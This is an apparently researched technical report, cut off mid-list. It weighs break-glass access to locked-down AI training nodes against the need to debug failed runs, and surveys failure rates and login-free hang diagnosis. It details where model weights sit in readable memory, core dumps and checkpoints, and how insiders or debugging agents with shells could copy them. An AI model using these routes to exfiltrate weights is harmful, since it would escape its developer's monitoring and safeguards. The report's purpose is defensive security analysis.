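# Emergency access to locked-down machines and the need to debug large AI training runs

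## How training runs fail and why their machines are locked

AI companies train large language models on clusters of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), in runs that can last for months. A run produces the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to copy to have the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that a thief who runs the weights on other hardware escapes the developer's monitoring and safeguards. Security teams therefore block routine access to the machines that hold the weights. But training runs also break, sometimes with no error message that explains why, and engineers want to log in to find the fault. A common compromise is break-glass access, which keeps the machines locked in normal times but lets an engineer log in during an emergency if the access is approved and recorded.

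### Splitting a model across GPUs

A frontier model does not fit on one GPU. Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the NVIDIA H100 GPUs that Meta used hold 80 gigabytes each. Training needs several times more memory because the optimizer (the routine that decides how far to move each weight) keeps its own running figures. For Adam, a common optimizer, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the extra memory at six times that of the weights.

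Engineers therefore divide the job among worker processes called ranks, usually one per GPU, in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism cuts the large matrices inside a layer into slices, one per rank. Pipeline parallelism divides the layers into successive stages, each run by its own group of ranks, and data pass from one stage to the next. Data parallelism copies that whole arrangement and feeds each copy different text. According to *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026), a design for locating faults during training, Llama 3 used eight slices, sixteen pipeline stages and 128 copies, which multiply to 16,384 GPUs.

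Dividing the model this way also affects how much of it an intruder can steal. On those figures, one complete copy of the weights occupies 128 GPUs. The eight GPUs of a stage normally share a server, so someone who logs in to one server and reads its GPU memory gets roughly a sixteenth of the model. A login that works across the cluster exposes the whole model, because it gives access to sixteen servers that together hold every stage.

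### Why the weights sit in readable memory

Confidential computing is a hardware feature that isolates a virtual machine and its GPU from the server's owner. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU and controls which code may read GPU memory. But a GPU can only calculate with unencrypted numbers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, reports that code and data must end up as plaintext in the GPU's own memory at run time. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), confidential computing leaves GPU memory unencrypted because the GPU reads the weights on every pass and encryption would slow each read too much.

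Sources disagree about whether newer NVIDIA GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the B100, the successor to the H100, does. Jain and colleagues, writing later, say the Blackwell generation, which includes the B100, only controls access to memory. The difference matters less for debugging, because memory encryption hinders somebody who probes the chip, but software with permission to use the GPU must still receive decrypted values to train anything. An engineer who logs in to find a fault is already inside the protected environment. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU and fully controls the GPU's configuration, so whoever takes over that machine undermines the protection.

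Jain and colleagues limit their defence to deployed models, partly because weights in training keep changing and sit in tightly managed clusters. This gives an outside thief a fair reason to prefer the finished model, but it is less reassuring when the thief has a login, since a copy from late in a run is nearly the finished model.

Copies also sit outside the GPU. A run regularly saves checkpoints, which hold the weights and everything else it needs to restart. Fetching these from remote storage is slow, so some operators keep recent ones in the servers' ordinary memory. ByteDance's system, described by Wan and colleagues, saves each rank's state in its own server's memory and in a partner server's. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which a healthy GPU writes its state to the server's memory so that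 a recovering GPU can fetch it over HTTP.

This makes recovery fast, but it also puts weights where general-purpose tools can read them. An administrator on a standard Linux server can read the memory of any process. Under the classic Linux rules, a debugger can also read the memory of other processes running under the same user account. *Yama*, the Linux kernel documentation page on a module that tightens those rules, warns that an attacker who compromises one program can attach to the user's other programs and extract credentials from them. On a training node, the attacker could extract a checkpoint the same way.

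### What a locked-down node lacks

A locked-down node is a training machine with no routine interactive login and with its debugging facilities restricted. The operator takes away four things:

- Interactive login. There is no remote shell such as SSH, so nobody types commands on the machine in the ordinary course of work.
- Attaching a debugger. A debugger can pause a running process and read its memory. Yama has settings that run from the classic rules, through "administrators only", to a level at which no process may attach to another. Nobody can reverse that last setting while the machine is running.
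- Core dumps. A core dump is a file holding a copy of a process's memory, usually written at a crash. GPUs can produce them as well. The feature is off until someone enables it, but NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* shows that a dump then includes, by default, every memory region it can access. For a large model that means hundreds of gigabytes, as vLLM's *CUDA Core Dump* (2025) warns, and much of it would be weights.
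- Unapproved programs. Only software on an approved list, normally with a cryptographic signature, may run. Without this rule the other three are weak, because a person who can start any program can bring a shell or a debugger along.

NVIDIA provides flags that leave the main classes of GPU memory out of a core dump, so an operator could permit only these reduced dumps. This works only if someone sets the flags correctly on every machine.

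Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives the fullest public description of such machines, though its servers are used for inference (answering users' requests) rather than training. They have no remote shell, interactive debugging or general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave the machine. Apple must sign all code, and nobody can add more at run time. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* reports that the company has since carried the core requirements over to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud, so the approach does not depend on Apple's own chips.

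Apple's purpose is to protect users' data, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar to protect model weights. It would put every system that touches the weights, including training systems, in an isolated "weight enclave" that runs only tested and signed code and has no interactive coding environment. The document is a preliminary draft of a future standard, so it shows what some security specialists want rather than how any cluster runs today.

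### How one rank stops the rest

In each training step, every rank runs its share of the text forward through its part of the model, then works backward to compute the gradient, which is how each weight should change. Matching ranks in the different copies of the model then combine their gradients so that all copies make the same update.

This combining happens through a collective, a communication step that all ranks in a group must join before any can continue. In AllReduce, a common collective, each rank contributes numbers and receives the total. *CCL-D* (2026), a diagnostic system for slow and hung jobs, divides the process into three phases. The host computer identifies the ranks in the group and sets up the channel between them, its processor launches a communication program on each GPU, and the GPUs exchange data. All ranks must use the same algorithm and protocol and issue the same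 number of operations. If one rank issues one operation too few, the others hang waiting for it.

In synchronous training, the usual kind, each rank must wait for the ranks it depends on before moving to the next step. One stalled rank stops its group, and because each rank belongs to several groups, the stall spreads until the whole job stops. The first alarm can then mislead, since, as Wang notes, a healthy rank may be the first to report a timeout because it was waiting.

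A rank can harm a run without stopping. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operational study of a smaller cluster, distinguishes fail-stop faults, in which a component stops working, from fail-slow faults, in which it keeps working but too slowly. One slow machine delays the entire run, often without any error code. The cluster's operators had no speed measurements for individual steps, and they found slow machines only by noticing that one session ran slower than another.

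In the standard design, one failed rank stops all the others, but engineers can relax this rule. Salpekar and colleagues built a version for Meta in which only the copy of the model containing the failed GPU goes offline. The other copies keep training, and the repaired copy fetches their latest state and rejoins. But each copy still consists of thousands of GPUs, and one failed rank still stops all the others in its copy.

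### Hangs, numerical faults and broken hardware

A hang is a failure in which the job stops progressing but reports no error. Wan and colleagues describe a ByteDance job that froze while evaluating a partly trained model, with one pipeline of six machines stuck in its communication steps. ByteDance's system replaced all six and restarted the run. Engineers stress-tested the removed machines for several days before learning that two had defective GPU cores. Other hangs at ByteDance came from faults in network management software and a mistake in how engineers had configured checkpoints.

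Numerical faults spoil a job's results without stopping it. One sign is NaN, short for "not a number", which a computer returns for an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so a single bad gradient can pass through an AllReduce to every rank in the group. Silent data corruption (SDC) is worse than a visible NaN because faulty hardware returns a wrong but ordinary-looking number and raises no error. Once the AllReduce has added that number to the total, nothing in the total identifies the rank it came from. The error can also persist in the weights, so Wang warns that a checkpoint may save without any problem and still contain the damage.

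Salpekar and colleagues describe a case at Meta in which 32 neighbouring weights in a two-trillion-weight model suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers used the weights' position in the model to find the server that held them, then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

Hardware and driver failures are more often easy to detect. The GPU reports a memory error it cannot correct, or the driver (the software the operating system uses to control the GPU) crashes. At Meta, a firmware bug made some solid-state drives read-only, and automatic checks found and removed the affected servers.

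These families describe what an operator sees, not necessarily the cause. The ByteDance hang came from broken hardware. A NaN can come from bad training data, a programming error or SDC. Even an explicit message can be ambiguous. Wan and colleagues report that an "illegal memory access" on a GPU may mean broken memory or a badly written program. The alarm is often not enough to identify the cause, so engineers ask for more data.

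### What counts as break-glass access

Standing access is permission that a person or program holds all the time. It is convenient, but anyone who steals the account gets all its permissions at once. With routine time-limited access, which vendors call just-in-time access, an engineer instead requests permission when a task needs it, and the permission expires automatically after a set period. These requests follow the normal rules. Break-glass access overrides the normal restrictions when something has gone wrong, so somebody approves it, the system logs it and somebody reviews it afterwards.

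Sources differ on what counts as "break-glass" access. IBM's *What is just-in-time access?* compares it to breaking the glass on a fire alarm and reserves it for work that cannot wait for an approver. The system lets the person in immediately and relies on heavy logging, a tight time limit and live alerts instead of prior approval. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, applies the term to accounts for emergencies in which normal administrator access is unavailable, but adds that some organisations use it for any administrator account in production. If people can use such an account on any day, they have standing access. For machines that hold weights, the stricter, emergency-only sense is the useful one. Access should normally require a second person's agreement, but designers still have to decide what happens when nobody answers.

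A time limit does not remove the danger from insiders. Anthropic grouped people who can request time-limited access to systems that process weights with people who have persistent access, and its 2025 protections do not address either group. Apple also objects that limits on a break-glass session are extremely hard to enforce once the session is under way. An administrator who backs up a server during an outage may accidentally copy sensitive data, and criminals target administrators' credentials because of what such sessions allow.

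Apple chose to provide no emergency access. That is probably workable for an inference service, because the operator can withdraw a faulty server and send requests to another. But a training run is a single calculation spread over all its machines, and a fault that nobody can locate may recur soon after a restart. Whether a training cluster could also do without emergency access depends on how much an engineer can diagnose from outside the machines.

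### Where the two needs collide

The richest diagnostic data lies in the same memory as the weights, and every minute of waiting idles the job.

Diagnostic data varies in sensitivity. Records of which collective each rank has joined contain no weights, and Salpekar and colleagues keep theirs in the server's memory rather than the GPU's. A stack trace, which lists the functions a process is executing at one moment, gives an engineer more information and need not contain weights either. But tools that take a stack trace from outside a process usually need the same permission as a debugger, so forbidding debuggers on a node may also block stack traces. A core dump without memory contents can show where a calculation failed, but an engineer needs the memory contents, which include the weights, to see the numbers it failed on.

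A stalled job keeps its GPUs reserved while they do nothing useful. If an approver takes twenty minutes to answer, the job may stand idle for twenty minutes more. Guessing the cause to save that time is also risky. According to Wang, a wrong guess can mean restarting the job on the same broken machine, removing a healthy one, or reloading a corrupted checkpoint.

Locking down machines probably interferes with debugging most when the fault is numerical. To resolve a hang, an engineer mainly needs to know which rank stopped and where, and many hardware failures come with an error code. To diagnose silent corruption, an engineer may need to examine the values themselves. Meta's engineers found their faulty server by looking at which weights had changed.

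## How often a failure needs a person: records from production runs

Large training runs fail several times a day, and automation handles most failures without an engineer. Operators publish good figures on how often runs fail and some on how long diagnosis takes. None appears to publish how often an engineer had to log in to a training machine, so any estimate of the need for break-glass access has to rely on indirect evidence.

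### Failure rates and how they scale

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the best-known record, though it is now more than two years old. In 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for work such as firmware upgrades and dataset changes, and the other 419 were unexpected. About 78% of the unexpected stops had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. The run still made progress during more than 90% of wall-clock time.

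Salpekar and colleagues report that a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. That is roughly nine a day for the whole job if each server holds eight GPUs. The job's effective training time was 95% to 97%. Faulty GPU computation had once been the leading cause of interruptions, but it fell to fourth place after Meta fixed particular failure modes and aggressively isolated malfunctioning GPUs.

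For a job on 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. Their own record from a 32,000-GPU job, scaled up in proportion to the number of GPUs, gives only about 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes. Scaling up Llama 3's failure rate the same way gives one every 30 minutes, which agrees with an outside estimate that *From Detection to Recovery* quotes. Salpekar and colleagues call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, and they do not explain the difference. A larger job may well fail more often per GPU, since it spans several buildings and has more network equipment that can fail, but 18 minutes is best treated as the pessimistic end of the range.

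Smaller clusters do not necessarily fail less often per GPU. *CCL-D* reports 91 interruptions in three months on a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, and *From Detection to Recovery* reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs. The records compare as follows when converted to a common rate.

| Record | GPUs | Failures per day | Failures per 1,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 7.8 | 0.47 |
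| Salpekar and colleagues, production job | about 32,000 | 9.2 | 0.29 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, figure for a larger job | 100,000 | 80 | 0.80 |
| *CCL-D* | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The figures differ partly because operators count different things. The 1,000-GPU cluster ran a varied mix of jobs, which probably fail more often than one settled job, and the 504-GPU count includes machines that had slowed down without stopping. Wang cites a higher figure of 100 to 230 critical failures a week on a cluster of roughly 10,000 GPUs. But a cluster can run many jobs at once, so those failures may not all have affected the same run.

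### What automation resolves

The largest public record comes from ByteDance, where Wan and colleagues counted incidents across 778,135 training jobs over three months. Their categories add up to about 55,000 incidents, most of which came with a clear error message. The rest included 5,506 hangs (9.9% of all incidents), 442 slowdowns and 148 cases of NaN values (0.3%). Engineers also manually restarted jobs 9,582 times (17.3%) to change the code or data.

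That is about seven incidents for every hundred jobs. Most of the jobs must have been small or short for one company to run so many in three months, so the average is a poor guide to a frontier run. The proportions are more useful. Hangs outnumbered NaN incidents by 37 to one, so NaN incidents, which probably conflict most with locked-down machines, are among the rarest faults.

For 19 of its largest jobs, each on at least 9,600 GPUs, ByteDance also published the share of failures that each of several methods resolved. Evicting a machine that live checks had flagged resolved 32.52%, trying again resolved 22.70%, and rolling back recent code resolved 9.20%. Only 1.23% needed a replay, in which the system reruns a reduced version of the job on small groups of machines to find the faulty one. These shares add up to about 66%. The list leaves out other automatic steps, such as running hardware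 tests after a job stops and comparing stack traces across machines to find the ones that differ, so the other third may not have needed a person.

Wan and colleagues also break down 300 resolved incidents from two pretraining jobs, one lasting three months and the other one month. Automatic eviction and restart resolved 199, code rollback 26 and stack-trace analysis 24. The remaining 51 were code or data changes that engineers had requested and the system applied. The breakdown has no category for human diagnosis, but it covers only incidents that one of these mechanisms resolved, so a failure that none of them could resolve would probably not appear.

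*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives one of the few direct counts of human involvement. Meta needed "significant manual intervention" three times in 54 days, and automation handled everything else. That is 0.6% of the 466 interruptions, or 0.7% of the unexpected ones. Meta does not define "significant", so the count may leave out smaller tasks, such as an engineer reading logs for twenty minutes.

People handle far more of the recovery work where the operator has built less automation. On the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, people carried out 17 of the 21 recoveries (81%). The cluster could also retry failed jobs automatically, about every 11 minutes, but 8 of the 12 series of retries failed to resume training, mostly because of software or network problems that a restart could not fix. In one series, 30 retries failed in a row. Meta, by contrast, counted under 1% of its interruptions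 as needing significant intervention. The definitions differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The need for people seems to depend at least as much on the operator's tools as on the faults.

### Restarts for code changes

Engineers change the code of a training job while it is under way. They add faster GPU routines, adjust the learning rate, skip batches of bad data or move to longer texts. Over ten days on 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance, a single job went through 28 runs because of failures and deliberate adjustments. These changes can't all wait until the next model, because some problems only appear at full scale and pretraining can last for months.

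New code also causes failures. Wan and colleagues traced one month of incidents in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs and found that users' code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses, 5 of 26 hangs and 1 of 4 NaN incidents. If a job fails just after an update, engineers cannot easily tell whether the code or a machine is at fault, so ByteDance's system tries a rollback before a replay.

An ordinary code update requeues the whole job, which took 454 to 768 seconds in ByteDance's tests, depending on scale. The company's system instead replaces the code in place, which took 46 to 65 seconds. It applies urgent fixes at once and holds the rest until the next failure, or for 24 hours by default if nothing fails. It records every change in a database.

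A code change therefore requires a person but no login. However, the new code runs on the machines that hold the weights and could copy them as easily as an engineer at a command prompt could. If an operator removes logins but lets one engineer push unreviewed code, that engineer could still copy the weights. The requirement for signed code described earlier prevents this only if somebody else reviews the code before it is signed. This review is less disruptive than emergency access because training can usually continue on the old code while the reviewer reads the new version, unless the job has already stopped and needs an urgent fix.

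### How long people take to find a fault

Failures with a clear error message rarely delay a run for long. ByteDance's system detects them in about a minute, and engineers or tools locate the cause in 2 to 15 minutes. Hangs take longer, partly because a hung job may log nothing until it times out after 30 or 60 minutes. Wan and colleagues describe one communication hang that took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. In another incident, engineers needed more than eight hours of offline stress testing to find the machines responsible for silent data corruption.

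NaN incidents also took ByteDance's automated system the longest to handle, averaging 4,289 seconds (about 71 minutes), compared with 93 seconds for errors from CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs. Both figures run from locating the failure to a successful restart and exclude any time before that.

A faulty server can keep interrupting a job until engineers identify it. Of the 678 interruptions on Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 involved numerical faults or silent data corruption. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, after investigations that lasted from several hours to several days. If engineers had identified each server at its first interruption, they could have avoided about 30 of the 37.

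Silent data corruption (SDC) is infrequent but regular on large runs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of SDC from permanent GPU faults, notes that Meta attributed six interruptions in Llama 3's training to SDC and that Google expected an SDC event every week or two while training Gemini.

Hangs and slowdowns take up more staff time in total because they are more common. In *CCL-D*'s record of 91 interruptions, they made up 35.2% of the incidents but 58.8% of the diagnosis time, or 70 hours. Each took a little over two hours to diagnose on average, compared with about 50 minutes for other incidents. The same paper reports that on clusters of up to 4,000 GPUs, engineers took an average of 47 hours to manually diagnose each of four hangs in the month before the company introduced its diagnostic tool. In the month after, the tool handled 18 hangs in about 6 minutes each. Four cases are too few to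 establish a typical manual time, and the tool may have caught easier hangs that engineers had previously missed, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

*L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest average diagnosis time over a large sample, 34.7 hours. It covers 428 failure reports from a cloud provider's training platform between May 2023 and April 2024, for jobs that used 941 accelerators on average. Diagnosis took more than a day for 41.9% of the failures.

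The 34.7-hour figure covers only failures that users reported to the platform's engineers, usually after trying to fix the problem themselves. It leaves out the many failures that a restart or an eviction would have cured. It also includes discussions between users, the platform's engineers and other teams, so it does not measure how much hands-on time an expert needs. Wang cites a much shorter time, an average of just over half an hour, for locating a faulty machine by hand, although some cases took days.

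A run can also resume before the failure is fully diagnosed. ByteDance's six suspect machines, described earlier, went through days of stress tests after the run had resumed on replacements. If the operator can guess which machines to remove, the slow part of the investigation can happen outside the run.

### Manual work without a login

Engineers whose work is recorded as "manual investigation" may not have logged in to a training machine. Jiang and colleagues found that engineers could diagnose 53.9% of the reported failures from training logs alone. For another 36.0%, they needed both logs and other monitoring data, such as GPU utilisation or network packet loss. In the remaining 10.1%, they found no useful clue in the logs. Users uploaded this material with their reports, so engineers did much of the work away from the failed machines. The logs averaged 16.92 gigabytes per failure, which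 helps explain why the work was slow.

A login would sometimes have been useless, because when a whole machine fails on that platform, it usually becomes unreachable and engineers cannot retrieve its logs. They learn of the failure when the machine stops sending its regular signal that it is running.

People also do manual work in the systems around the training machines. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of a family of language models, records that someone had to queue a new job by hand after every error, and that the cluster's scheduler could have done much of this automatically. On the 504-GPU cluster, some automatic retries failed for hours because nobody had renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement. A person had to fix this in the licensing system, not on a machine that held weights.

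Software agents now do some of the debugging. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system at Amazon in which a coding agent runs checks, proposes causes and tests them in smaller reruns. A human reviewer approves the agent's plan, decides on critical changes and confirms each problem. *Plumbline* still describes the tracing of failures in general as "slow and largely manual". If such agents become common, operators will need to count agents' access to training machines as well as their staff's, since an agent with a shell can also copy weights.

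No operator seems to have published the number of break-glass sessions on its training machines, with the reason for each one. Without those records, we can't establish how often engineers need emergency access. The closest available estimate comes from Temporal, a cloud software company, and concerns access to its Amazon Web Services accounts. Temporal estimates that time-limited access cut the hours for which engineers held permissions to 12.5% of the previous level. It based this figure on an assumption, not a count from its logs, that half its engineers would need half the accounts for half of each day (½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%).

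The best available bounds are therefore rough. Llama 3's training run needed three significant manual interventions, which suggests that under 1% of failures on a well-automated run need substantial human work, and some of that work may not require a login. Meta's later record suggests a higher figure if every numerical fault is counted as needing a person, since these faults made up 5.5% of interruptions and often needed manual investigation. Neither record covers a run on locked-down machines. Engineers without their usual tools might need emergency access more often, or they might build better remote diagnostics and need it less.

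### What a wait for approval costs

Suppose that a job has stopped, that nobody can resolve the failure without logging in, and that the engineer must wait for approval. The expected loss is:

GPU-hours lost per day = idle GPUs × failures per day × share needing entry × wait in hours

Meta's pessimistic rate for 100,000 GPUs is 80 failures a day. If 1% of those failures required an engineer to access a machine, engineers would request access about four times every five days. If each approval took 30 minutes and all the GPUs sat idle during the wait, the cluster would lose 100,000 × 80 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 40,000 GPU-hours a day, or about 1.7% of its daily capacity of 2.4 million.

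The 1% is an assumption, and the loss is proportional to it. If 5.5% of failures needed entry, the loss would be about 220,000 GPU-hours a day, or 9%. If failures came every 50 minutes, as Meta's smaller job implies, and 1% needed entry, the loss would be about 14,000 GPU-hours a day, or 0.6%.

A loss of 1.7% is small compared with what such a cluster already loses to ordinary recovery. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a fully synchronous job at this scale takes up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for training, an effective training time of 44%.

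Rare long waits could matter more than routine ones. On the 504-GPU cluster, median downtime was 3.3 hours when people handled the recovery and 1.9 hours when automatic retries succeeded, but manual recoveries took up to 53 hours because some failures came at night or on a weekend. A 53-hour wait on 100,000 GPUs would waste 5.3 million GPU-hours, as much as four months of the routine loss. The operator of such a cluster would surely have staff on call, but if two people have to approve access, both have to be reachable even on a Sunday night. Ensuring this probably matters more than cutting a 30-minute approval to 20 minutes.

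The operator can also reduce the number of GPUs that wait after a failure. Meta's fault-tolerant design, described earlier, takes only the affected copy of the model, or replica, offline. Meta tested it on about 98,000 GPUs, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192. The design generally uses 10 to 20 replicas. With more replicas, each failure would remove less capacity, but training would use more memory because every replica must hold the full training state.

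If only one replica in 12 has to wait for approval, the loss falls by a factor of 12. If the operator can also identify the faulty server, it can swap in a spare so that only the faulty server has to wait for the engineer.

| What waits for approval | Idle GPUs | GPU-hours lost per day | Share of cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole job | 100,000 | 40,000 | 1.7% |
| One replica of 12 | about 8,300 | about 3,300 | 0.14% |
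| One evicted server | 8 | 3.2 | 0.0001% |

These figures cover only the wait for approval. Stopping and restarting the affected machines also takes time, whether or not anybody logs in. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that replicas reduce the full stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raise effective training time from 44% to 80%. In every 18 minutes, the job trains on all its replicas for 8 minutes, trains on eleven for 7, and stops for 3.

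The 80% looks slightly optimistic. In the test, the job stalled for about three minutes when a replica failed and for roughly another 100 seconds when it rejoined. With those delays, the same calculation gives about 72%, which is still far better than 44%. Meta has since fixed two causes of delay and expects the first stall to halve, which would bring the total back to around three minutes, but it had not yet repeated the test at full scale.

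Replicas make it easier for an operator to insist on proper approval before a login, because most of the job carries on in the meantime. This only works if the operator knows which replica contains the fault, which is obvious when a server crashes. But a corrupted gradient spreads to every replica, and an operator who can't trace it may have to stop them all. Replicas also don't make the login itself any safer, since each one holds a complete set of weights.

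## Diagnosing hangs without logging in: deployed systems and injected faults

An operator has to find a faulty server before swapping it out. When a training run hangs, several companies now find the faulty server automatically, without anybody logging in.

The first sign of a hang is often a watchdog timeout. *Flight Recorder*, PyTorch's article about a diagnostic tool in its open-source training library, explains that a monitoring thread on each rank checks whether every collective has finished. If a collective exceeds a time limit, ten minutes by default, the thread raises an error and stops the job. Almost any fault can produce this error, and the collective it names may not be the one that went wrong.

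### The flight recorder

The flight recorder is a buffer in each rank's ordinary memory that lists the collectives the rank has scheduled. Each entry gives the type of collective, the size and number format of its inputs and outputs, the lines of code that called it, and how far it got (scheduled, started on the GPU or completed). The entries do not include the values in the inputs or outputs. When a timeout occurs, a separate network channel signals every rank, including stuck ones, to write its buffer to storage. Meta gets a complete set of records nearly every time.

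Engineers then compare the records away from the training machines, and any mismatch in the type or order of the collectives shows where the ranks diverged. In one Meta job training a recommendation system, GPUs were stuck in two versions of an all-to-all, a collective in which every rank sends different data to each of the others. Engineers first looked into why the code had chosen two versions, but the recorded call stacks showed that the calls came from two consecutive steps of the program. Wrong input sizes had let some ranks finish the first step early and move on while the rest were still waiting in it.

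The recorder shows that a rank failed to join a collective, but not what the rank was doing instead. For that, PyTorch recommends also collecting a stack trace from each rank's main thread, which the recorder does not capture.

### Grouping stack traces at ByteDance

ByteDance's system collects those stack traces automatically. It starts when a job shows signs of a hang, such as ten minutes with no traffic on the network that links the GPU servers. A program on each machine captures the traces and uploads them to a central analyser, which then takes three steps:

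1. It picks out the processes that belong to the training job, including those that load data or save checkpoints, because the cause may lie in one of these and not in the main process.
2. It groups identical stack traces by comparing their text. It treats the largest groups as healthy and the rest as outliers.
3. It looks for a parallel group that the outliers share, such as one pipeline, and evicts every machine in it.

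Wan and colleagues give an example with 16 machines and four copies of a model, each running as a pipeline across four machines. Machines 0 to 11 have finished their backward pass and are waiting to combine gradients, so their traces match. Machine 15, which runs the last stage of the fourth pipeline, has stalled in an all-gather, a collective in which ranks pool their pieces of data. Machine 14 is stuck sending gradients, and machines 12 and 13 are stuck receiving them. These four machines' traces differ from the majority and partly from one another, but all four machines belong to the same pipeline. The system evicts machines 12 to 15 and restarts the job on replacements, without establishing which of the four was faulty.

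The method assumes that most healthy machines show the same trace during a single fault. This probably holds for many hangs, but a network fault can leave every rank inside the same collective. The traces may then be identical, leaving no outliers to evict.

For jobs that slow down without stopping, ByteDance's system repeats the comparison every ten seconds for five rounds and evicts the parallel group it flags most often. *CCL-D* rates stack analysis as unable to find slow ranks, but the paper tested its own version, based on two other tools, so the result is weak evidence about ByteDance's repeated sampling.

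### Why evicting eight machines can be enough

ByteDance deliberately evicts more machines than are faulty, a practice called over-eviction. In its 9,600-GPU job, one pipeline spans eight machines, of which only one or two are typically faulty. Evicting the whole pipeline therefore removes six or seven healthy machines, but it lets the job restart before anyone knows which machine caused the hang.

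By a rough calculation, over-eviction wastes less GPU time than diagnosing a hang by hand. If engineers took 90 minutes to find the fault, as they did in the ByteDance case described earlier, a 9,600-GPU job would lose 14,400 GPU-hours. If six or seven healthy machines instead spent three days in stress tests, the operator would lose about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Even with ten days of tests, the loss would be smaller than with manual diagnosis.

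Evicting a whole pipeline requires spare machines. ByteDance sizes its standby pool on the assumption that machines fail independently, and it kept four spares for a test job of 1,024 machines. Under the published settings, one pipeline in that job filled eight machines, so evicting it would empty the pool and leave the operator four short. ByteDance also pairs machines from different parallel groups for in-memory checkpoint backups, because if both partners were in the same pipeline, one eviction would remove both copies.

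Eviction also creates a security risk that Wan and colleagues do not discuss. In an ordinary dense model, the machines of one pipeline together hold every stage, so evicting them takes a complete copy of the weights out of the running job. The weights may remain in server memory and on local disks, where ByteDance keeps checkpoints. The operator should therefore erase both before engineers log in to investigate. This has little downside, because stress tests do not need the weights, but somebody has to make it an automatic part of eviction.

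Over-eviction also doesn't fix faulty code, and the share of hangs that operators attribute to software varies widely. Users' code caused only 5 of the 26 ByteDance hangs mentioned earlier. At Meta, according to PyTorch, more than 60% of watchdog timeouts come from CPU-side problems, such as slow data loading or one rank taking a different path through the code, and only 20% to 30% come from the network or hardware. *CCL-D*, which describes a tool used at the Chinese company Ant Group, attributes 29.3% of hangs to hardware or driver faults and 58.9% to ranks running inconsistent operations.

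The gap exists partly because ByteDance counts storage and network-management software as infrastructure. ByteDance's 26 hangs also come only from jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, where the code is probably better tested, while three of the four training frameworks in Meta's figures train recommendation systems. If most of an operator's hangs come from its own code, a job will often hang again after its machines are replaced. ByteDance's system handles this by rolling back recent code when a job fails again after an eviction.

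### Two wait-for graphs at Meta

Meta's tool tries to identify the faulty server automatically. Every 5 to 20 seconds, it fetches records of collectives from all GPUs. When a job hangs, the tool builds a wait-for graph, in which an arrow runs from each blocked item to whatever it is waiting for. An item with incoming arrows but no outgoing ones is a leaf, and every other item is ultimately waiting for a leaf.

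The first graph shows which collectives are waiting for which others. Its leaves are the collectives that block the whole job. For each of these, the tool builds a second graph of the ranks inside the collective, using records of whether each rank failed to join or joined but made no progress. The leaves of the second graph are the ranks that the job is ultimately waiting for.

A job with four ranks can illustrate this. Suppose ranks 0 and 1 hold one copy of a model and ranks 2 and 3 hold another. Within each copy, the two ranks first exchange partial results, and then each rank combines its gradients with the matching rank in the other copy (0 with 2, and 1 with 3). Rank 3 freezes before the first exchange:

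- Rank 2 waits for rank 3 in the exchange within their copy.
- Rank 0 has finished its own exchange and waits to combine gradients with rank 2.
- Rank 1 has also finished and waits to combine gradients with rank 3.

Three healthy ranks are now stuck in three different collectives, and any of them could report the first timeout. In the first graph, the leaf is the exchange between ranks 2 and 3. Both gradient collectives wait for it because neither rank can move on until it finishes. In the second graph, rank 2 has joined the exchange and rank 3 has not, so the tool names rank 3.

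The whole analysis takes under five seconds, even on jobs with 32,000 GPUs or more, so most of the time lost to a hang is spent noticing it and restarting the job. The records typically take up less than a megabyte per GPU.

To test the tool, Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 failures into dozens of training jobs over several days, each failure causing a hang. Each job used hundreds of GPUs. The tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases and included it on a short list of candidates in the rest. These misses usually arose because the records did not show whether the sender or the receiver in a collective was at fault. A login might settle this, but an operator can avoid logging in by evicting every server on the list, as ByteDance would.

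### Counting messages with CCL-D

Ant Group's tool monitors each collective in more detail by counting the sends and receives between GPUs that make it up. In a successful collective, all comparable ranks carry out the same number of each. The tool adds counters to the communication program on the GPU, and a thread on the server's CPU reads them.

A collective that runs for more than five minutes raises an alarm. According to *CCL-D*, 97% of the cases that passed this limit on Ant Group's clusters never recovered. The tool then compares the ranks in the group:

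- If a rank's count of collectives has not advanced, that rank never joined, and the tool names it.
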